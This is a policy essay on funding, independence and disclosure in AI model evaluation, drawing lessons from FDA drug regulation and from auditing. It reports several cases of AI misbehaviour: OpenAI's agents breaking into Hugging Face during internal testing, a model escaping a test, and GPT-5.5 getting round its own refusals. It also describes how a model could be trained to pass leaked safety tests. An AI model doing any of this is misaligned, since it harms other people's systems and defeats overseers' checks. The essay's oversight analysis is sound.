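Drug companies pay for much of their own regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) puts the agency's budget for the 2026 fiscal year at $7.07 billion, of which $3.64 billion (52%) comes from industry fees. Fees fund 73% of the FDA's human drugs programme. Fee income has grown 32% since 2021, while money from Congress has grown only 4%. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) depends on fees even more. According to the EMA's *Funding*, they provide around 91.5% of its €615.5 million budget for 2026. The agency expects to pass €240.4 million of that to national regulators, whose staff do much of the scientific work.

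These shares are less alarming than the case of TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants might suggest, because a drug company can't choose its regulator as a device manufacturer can choose its notified body. Congress also uses a formula to set the total that the FDA may collect in prescription drug fees, so the agency can't raise its income by approving more drugs.

Companies have more influence over the FDA's timetable. The FDA negotiates the fees and its goals for review speed with manufacturers, and Congress renews the arrangement every five years. The industry seems to have got faster reviews in return. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of earlier research, cites Olson's finding that the fees led to shorter reviews and Carpenter and colleagues' finding that the extra staff improved the agency's performance.

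Faster reviews help patients if the drug works, but reviewers may miss things when a deadline is close. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, it counts more against the deadlines than against the fees, since an agency funded entirely by taxes could also rush to meet a deadline. The fees, the deadlines and the extra staff arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate.

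### How advisers with financial ties vote

Individual members of the FDA's advisory committees can also have conflicts of interest, because the specialists who know most about a disease have often worked for the companies that sell treatments for it. Federal law bars members from taking part in a matter that could affect their own financial interests, unless the FDA grants a waiver.

*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes the two tests the FDA was using in 2006 to decide whether to waive a member's conflict of interest. It could grant a waiver if the interest was too small to be likely to affect the member's integrity, or if its need for the member outweighed the conflict. In 2007 Congress limited the number of waivers and required the FDA to post the type and size of each waived interest, and its reasons for the waiver, normally at least 15 days before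 the meeting. Congress removed the limit in 2012 but kept the disclosure rule.

The best-known study of how these ties relate to votes is Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). It covers 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes on individual questions at 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter compared members with and without financial ties and reported the differences as *odds ratios*. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean if a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor.

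| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | Chance of such a vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | No significant difference | About 50% |
| To the sponsor alone | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone | 4.97 | 83% |

The estimate in the last row is less precise than the one above it, because fewer members had that kind of tie. A company may invite specialists onto its board because they already like its drugs, so the study can't show that money changed anyone's vote. If the pattern in the second row carried over to AI, an evaluator that works for several rival developers might be less biased than one that works for only one.

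These ties probably changed few committee decisions. In a *JAMA* study of meetings from 2001 to 2004, Lurie and colleagues (2006) found that excluding members with conflicts would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would not have changed which side had the majority. The FDA itself has been more lenient than its advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* covers prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The agency usually followed its advisers, but when the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely to favour approval.

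Disclosure rules can also miss whole categories of people. Committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who often belong to advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to drug companies' funding of those groups than to the scientists' own finances.

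The FDA's own reviewers may also be thinking about their next job. A *BMJ* study of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs found that 15 later left the agency and worked or consulted for the drug industry (Bien and Prasad, 2016). This doesn't show that any of them went easy on a future employer. The FDA would also probably struggle to recruit cancer specialists if it barred them from the industry for life.

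### The auditors of Gujarat

None of these medical studies assigned financial ties at random, so we can't be certain what the ties caused. The strongest experiment comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, much as a device manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body.

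Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
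3. Independent engineers went back to some of the factories, also chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors often reported that factories complied when they did not. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories under the new rules then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

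Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so dishonest individuals can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much a common pool would achieve without random assignment or repeat measurements.

The lesson from Gujarat applies best to AI tests that, like soot measurements, can be repeated. A second evaluator can rerun a sample of the first one's tests and see whether the scores agree. A judgement that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe can't be checked this way, because honest experts may disagree and there is no correct reading to compare with theirs. Gujarat's regulator could also close factories that broke the rules, which gave their owners a reason to clean up once the reports became accurate. There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results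 as Gujarat's auditors did. They are more likely to word a criticism gently or not pursue an awkward question.

### Who pays the evaluators

AI evaluators have made quite different choices about money.

| Evaluator | Main sources of money | Remaining ties to developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office | Free use of their models; dependence on access |
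| SecureBio | Grants, government contracts and some payments from developers | Some developers cover the cost of their own evaluations |
| Apollo Research | Fees, investors and some philanthropy | Developers pay for evaluations and could buy its products |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Dependence on access |

METR has the strictest policy on payment. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. In an earlier post, METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, listed its openness to such donations among its conflicting incentives, though even then senior decision-makers could not give and employees' donations had to stay below half of METR's funding.

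METR still uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. In March, a hacker used up $600,000 worth of it, which gives some idea of its value. Even a developer that has never paid METR could make its work considerably harder by ending this free access.

SecureBio asks companies to cover the costs of some assessments and accepts no payment for others. It states in each public report whether it took money, and never accepts payment that depends on the result. It has also won contracts to develop biological tests for the EU's AI Office and its American counterpart (SecureBio, 2026).

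SecureBio's ties to OpenAI are more complicated. OpenAI covered the cost of SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.5. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has almost the same board, has also granted $17.2 million to SecureBio's separate outbreak-detection division. While that grant was pending, SecureBio published its concerns about GPT-5.5, which on several tests appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave the answer by solving a closely related problem. SecureBio would probably have left this out if it had been trying to please a donor.

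Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite view from METR on fees. Apollo generally asks companies to pay the market rate because it argues that a healthy evaluation industry needs fair pay. Like SecureBio, it rejects payment that depends on the outcome. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation, and Apollo doesn't accept separate grants or investments from the companies it evaluates.

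In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) describes a new product division whose first tools monitor AI agents and whose first customers will be companies that lead in building or using such agents. Some of those customers could be developers whose models Apollo also tests. Apollo has reserved two seats on its future board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. These seats may help Apollo resist pressure from investors, but they do less to reduce the temptation to go easy on a large customer.

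Accounting has a well-known precedent. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while it was meant to be checking Enron's accounts. The firm ignored signs of fraud when they appeared. Apollo's case differs in many ways, but Apollo could reasonably publish a list of the developers that buy its products.

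Government institutes don't rely on commercial fees. Brundage and colleagues say the UK institute has £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff, and that its American counterpart has far less. Both answer to politicians, who may want good relations with large AI companies, and both have depended on developers to give them access voluntarily.

### The pressure to keep access

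METR's experience shows that a developer can influence an evaluator that refuses its money. METR says its need for good working relationships shaped the Frontier Risk Report, including the offer of silent withdrawal. This influence didn't require threats, and Brundage and colleagues expect evaluators to feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access.

But METR has also criticised a company in public while depending on it. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or its weaker models automating research. METR thought Anthropic's survey of 16 employees provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get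 well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR also found that Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, although a model that greatly speeds up human researchers could contribute to the same danger much earlier. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, but METR still found the argument inadequate in its updated review.

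METR's review is evidence against developers having captured it, because a captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish such a review. It is weaker evidence about how METR would behave if more were at stake. METR agreed that the risk was very low, and Opus 4.6 was already on sale, so Anthropic lost some credibility but did not have to delay a product. A harder test would come if METR concluded before a major release that the model was too dangerous to sell.

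### Paying from a common pool

Koivula and Tlaie propose something close to the Gujarat system. Each leading AI company would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year would each contribute about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and would move them to a different company after a set period so that evaluators and companies didn't become too comfortable with each other.

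They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund and an independent nonprofit could run it. There is a small precedent. According to its *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum has worked with the AI Safety Fund to support new biosecurity tests, including one that SecureBio developed. But paying someone to write a test is less sensitive than paying someone to judge a donor's unreleased model.

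Pooling developers' contributions would make it much harder for one developer to reward a friendly evaluator. Developers could still cut their contributions together after a year of unfavorable reports, so a compulsory levy would be safer than a voluntary fund. The FDA's experience suggests that companies would also bargain over the terms. Bargaining over how quickly evaluators work might be tolerable, but companies should have no say over who does the evaluations.

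Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because very few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons. A random choice between two of them isn't much of a safeguard. The fund also couldn't grant access to a model, so an evaluator with a guaranteed fee would still depend on the developer for that.

Brundage and colleagues mention other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Insurers have an interest in knowing the true risk because they lose money if they underestimate it. This incentive works best for ordinary losses, since an insurer that could never pay for a global catastrophe has less reason to spend money measuring how likely one is.

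### Cooling-off periods and accreditation

A *cooling-off period* is a minimum gap between working for a company and auditing it, in either order. The idea is sensible, but it would further shrink a small pool of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier models, and many of the best-qualified experts own shares in the developers. As a compromise, they would bar anyone who leads an audit from directly holding shares in the company under review, but let recent employees help with a narrow technical task if the auditor discloses it.

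Financial auditors also have rules that limit how much they can rely on one client, usually to 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An AI auditor would struggle to comply. Even if all its clients paid the same amount, it would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and METR's pilot involved only four developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit might be needed, or that auditors could earn money from other work. That work would have to exclude consulting for the same developers, or it would recreate Arthur Andersen's conflict of interest.

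Accreditation would let customers and governments distinguish competent evaluators from firms that only offer a quick certificate. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity, and extra training for academics who want to take part. An accreditation body should license enough evaluators before any law requires their work, to avoid a shortage like that of notified bodies.

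Someone also needs to check accredited auditors' work afterwards. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed American companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. They suggest it could also have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, the nearest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. To protect the overseer from capture, they would give it several sources of funding and put many people from outside both industries on its board.

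### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be independent and still too shallow to support its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit.

| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system through an API, some private information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–$600,000 |
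| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods, several sources of income, published terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and the right to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Money must come from someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year |
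| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware itself, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but the limited list of approved staff may not allow all the interviews that level requires.

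The levels are more precise than the word "audited". Without them, a developer could advertise three weeks of API tests in the same words as a year-long investigation. The cost estimates are very rough, but if they are about right, money needn't be the main obstacle. One $10 million contribution to Koivula and Tlaie's fund would pay for at least 16 audits at AAL-1.

The independence column is the scheme's weak point. An auditor at AAL-1 relies most on the developer's word, yet it faces the lightest rules on conflicts of interest. The developer could still pay its auditor at both of the levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend for now. They recognise the problem and wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but they did not choose one. Several of them work for METR, Apollo or other organisations that would get more work if auditing spread. This is a good reason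 for someone else to set the final rules, though not a reason to reject the scheme.

### An audit the developer can't refuse

Illinois has gone further than California or New York. In July 2026 it became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

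A legal duty to be audited makes auditors less dependent on the developer for access, because a developer that must have an audit every year can't respond to criticism by ending audits altogether. But the developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. If developers choose and pay their auditors, Illinois could end up with an audit market like Gujarat's before the experiment, where every factory was audited but most of the reports were of little use. The state could reduce that risk by having someone other than the developer assign the auditors, or by paying a second team to repeat a random sample of their tests.

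## Where does the comparison with medicines break down?

An annual audit like the one Illinois will require tells people what an auditor found. Some people want the government to go further and approve each frontier model before its release, as the FDA approves drugs. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern AI, called for such a system in October, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. The Noema essay *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI companies have already broken their voluntary promises. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful AI.

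The policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson think a licensing regime would bring "technological stagnation" and cause the United States to lose its lead. The technology writer Ben Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. Critics like these object mainly to new controls on building and releasing models. Developers don't need to wait for permission under a public register of assessments, so this objection doesn't apply to most of the medical lessons about disclosure.

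*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the American research group AI Now Institute, draws on a meeting of experts on drugs and AI and compares the FDA's work with AI one function at a time. It concludes that the FDA's approach suits a finished product with a known use much better than the general-purpose model underneath, because nobody can list everything people will do with that model. It calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no side on whether the US needs a new agency. The institute was most impressed by how the FDA makes companies produce information. Drug companies were once about as opaque as AI developers are now, and they learned much of what we know about drugs because they needed evidence to get their products approved.

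### Evaluators who can't say no

The AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's power to its control over whether a drug reaches the market, and found no equivalent control for AI in 2024. This is a serious objection to copying the medical rules on access, because a developer can usually refuse an evaluator's request and still release the model.

The EU's AI Office now has more power than most evaluators. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the office has been able to use since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can also call for changes, which under the AI Act's *Article 93* (European Commission) can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Fines can reach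 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But the AI Office's power to intervene is closer to a power of recall than to drug approval, because a developer doesn't need the office's permission to release a model. The FDA can refuse a drug simply because the sponsor hasn't shown that it works, whereas the AI Office has to find a reason to intervene. The FDA's influence drops sharply once a drug is on sale, according to the AI Now Institute. The problem can be worse for AI, because a recall can't retrieve copies of a model once the developer has published its weights.

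The office has been fairly cautious so far. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with developers as "a first tool of choice". In October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's hacking incidents, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the requests covered external evaluation, among other subjects. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The office also has few staff for this work. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

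The United States has mostly had proposals:

- In July the White House was close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported doubts about how voluntary it really was.
- The same month, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
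- In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Their draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
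- In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could stop a model, but only if at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) accused it of letting technology firms decide how many deaths were acceptable.
- On 4 December the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal to require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys certain systems, and to ban the most dangerous ones. According to the institute, no federal law yet requires a risk evaluation before release.

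The Senate draft comes closest to the FDA's position because it combines a duty to provide evidence with a power to refuse. Anthropic's threshold would be hard to use before a release, when an evaluator can rarely estimate the number of likely deaths.

These differences don't justify more secrecy, because an evaluator that can't stop a release has less influence than the FDA and so depends more on what it can tell other people. Doctors and insurers can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug that the FDA has approved, and the AI Now Institute regards them as a second line of defence. A bank choosing an AI model could play a similar role, but only if it can read the evaluation.

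### Harm before anything goes on sale

Unlike a new pill locked in a warehouse, an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally, as well as before release.

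The EU's powers fit this problem badly. According to the European Commission, the EU's rules on general-purpose models apply to companies that place such models on the EU market. The AI Act also exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But legal experts have questioned whether the law reaches that far.

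Drug law is a better guide here than a comparison with product approval suggests, because oversight begins earlier. Before a company first tests a new drug in people, it has to send the FDA its plan, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. The nearest equivalent in AI is when a developer first gives a new model real work inside the company, with access to the company's code and computers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) also draws on FDA oversight beyond the point of sale, from before a product's design to monitoring after its release.

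There are several ideas for such a gate. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels defined by government, like those for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle germs, and independent examiners stationed inside the companies. Lorica finds it reasonable in principle to require an evaluation before a model helps build its successor, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model had met them. This is hard to settle because nobody has agreed how safe a model must be before it can edit its developer's code, whereas the FDA has ethical rules and decades of early trials to guide it.

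Given this objection, an evaluator that tests an unreleased model should send its findings to a regulator straight away and publish them by a fixed date, as with a sealed register entry. If a model has already broken into someone's computers, the victim needs to know immediately.

### Findings with a short life

The blood-pressure pill that a patient takes next year should contain the same active ingredient as the one tested in the trial, but a developer may have replaced its AI model by then. The AI Now Institute calls a drug "a fixed object" and contrasts it with AI systems that vary. This slightly overstates the difference, because manufacturers do change how they make drugs, and doctors discover side effects years after approval.

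An evaluation gives only a "snapshot", according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute suggests testing a model again after a significant change, such as when the developer trains it for a particular field or lets it search the web. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, if someone else releases better software for running it as an agent or finds a new way around its safeguards.

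Repeating a full evaluation after every update would be impractical, so the UK institute used three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they produce a worrying or surprising result, testers spend another week or two looking more closely. The deepest tests can take several weeks. But if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody orders the deeper tests, and the institute acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how often this would happen.

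If findings go out of date quickly, evaluators have to publish quickly. The EMA's 120-day schedule for clinical reports is reasonable for a medicine that may stay in use for decades, but the same delay would have taken up more than a third of the time between METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator should also state exactly which version it tested and which changes would make the result out of date. Otherwise a developer could keep advertising a favourable report on a model it has since altered.

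### Tests that can't certify safety

The UK institute wrote before February 2025 that the science was "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a model as safe. Testing has improved since then, but the main difficulty remains. Testers try to find the most a model can do by rewording prompts, giving it tools and sometimes training it further. If they fail to get a dangerous result, they can't be sure that a more determined attacker would fail too. The institute also found that a model's performance could vary greatly between different kinds of hacking, so testers can't infer much from a poor result on one kind about how the model would do on the others.

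Drug trials usually have a clearer question than AI evaluations, because the FDA and the sponsor agree on a primary outcome, such as a fall in blood pressure. As the AI Now Institute points out, the makers of general-purpose AI seldom make a claim specific enough to test like this. The FDA also weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, while AI evaluators have mostly looked for risks. A regulator can't decide whether to block a model solely from a finding that it gives hackers some help.

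Even the FDA is still working out how to judge medical devices that use generative AI. An FDA discussion paper proposes sorting them by how independently they act and how much a wrong answer would matter. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the general idea but wants changes.

Government testing bodies have agreed on some principles. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes discussions in a network whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. The members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods and choices so that, in principle, others can repeat the tests. They couldn't agree on how flexible a standard report should be, and they had no settled way to test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards,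 rather than the model alone.

I expect critics of an FDA for AI to cite this uncertainty as an argument against any official seal of approval, and they would have a good case. A certificate based on weak tests could reassure customers without protecting them, and the AI Now Institute itself warns of "check-box certification". *Certified Safe* (2024), which supports pre-release approval of frontier models, recommends several preparatory steps first. But drug regulators didn't start with settled methods either. The need to satisfy the FDA gave companies a reason to develop better ones.

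AI evaluators don't yet have the long record or the familiar standards that help doctors trust the EMA, so they should publish more of their reasoning than a drug regulator needs to, including what would have changed their minds.

### Questions that leak

Publishing an AI test can change its result, because the questions may end up in the next model's training data. Drug trials don't have this problem, since publishing the plan for a blood-pressure trial doesn't change what the pill does in the body. The UK institute noticed a related problem in its own work. Testers can overestimate a model's abilities if they use the same tasks to draw them out and to measure them, so the institute keeps a separate set of tasks for each purpose.

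Suppose a model can really answer 60% of the questions on a test, but 30% of the questions have leaked and it has memorised all of those answers. If the leaked questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its expected score is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$$

If the developer had promised extra safeguards at a score of 70%, the leak would trigger them even though the model's real ability was only 60%. The developer would spend money on safeguards it hadn't committed to at that level of ability, but this mistake is fairly safe. A leak is more dangerous when the questions test good behaviour, such as whether the model refuses to help a criminal, because a developer could train the model to pass them without making it safer elsewhere.

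This is a reason for more secrecy than medicine needs, but only about the questions and detailed answers. The secrecy can also be temporary, much as doctors in a blinded trial don't learn who received the placebo until the trial ends. When an evaluator replaces a set of questions, it can publish the old one so that outsiders can check whether the test was any good. Writing a new set takes experts a lot of time, which gives evaluators some reason to keep old questions secret for too long. Before a set is published, they can show it to another evaluator or use double-blind testing to keep it from the developer.

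### Findings that are dangerous in themselves

A leaked AI evaluation could help someone attack a power station, whereas a leaked trial report could embarrass a patient or help a competitor. The international network left open how much evaluators should share, because sharing methods can help others reproduce a dangerous ability. It thought this problem would matter less for tests of harmless abilities, so an exception to disclosure needn't cover most of an evaluator's work.

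National security also complicates the comparison. The UK institute says that working out how a model could lead to real harm often requires sensitive information about possible attackers. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a terrorist group has the materials for a weapon but lacks one laboratory skill. A government evaluator might then test whether a model can teach that skill. Publishing the reason for choosing that test could show the group what to work on and reveal that someone had been watching it.

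The medical presumption in favour of publishing the full report doesn't hold when explaining the reason for a test would reveal dangerous information, such as a hazardous step in biology. That reason should go only to vetted specialists, while the public gets the conclusion.

The government may not be a neutral recipient of evaluation findings. An agency that learns of a new way to break into computers might want to keep it secret so that it can use it. Someone outside that agency needs to check whether the secrecy is justified. A committee of legislators with security clearance could do this, with help from technical staff. Committees of Congress can already see drug companies' manufacturing secrets in much the same way.
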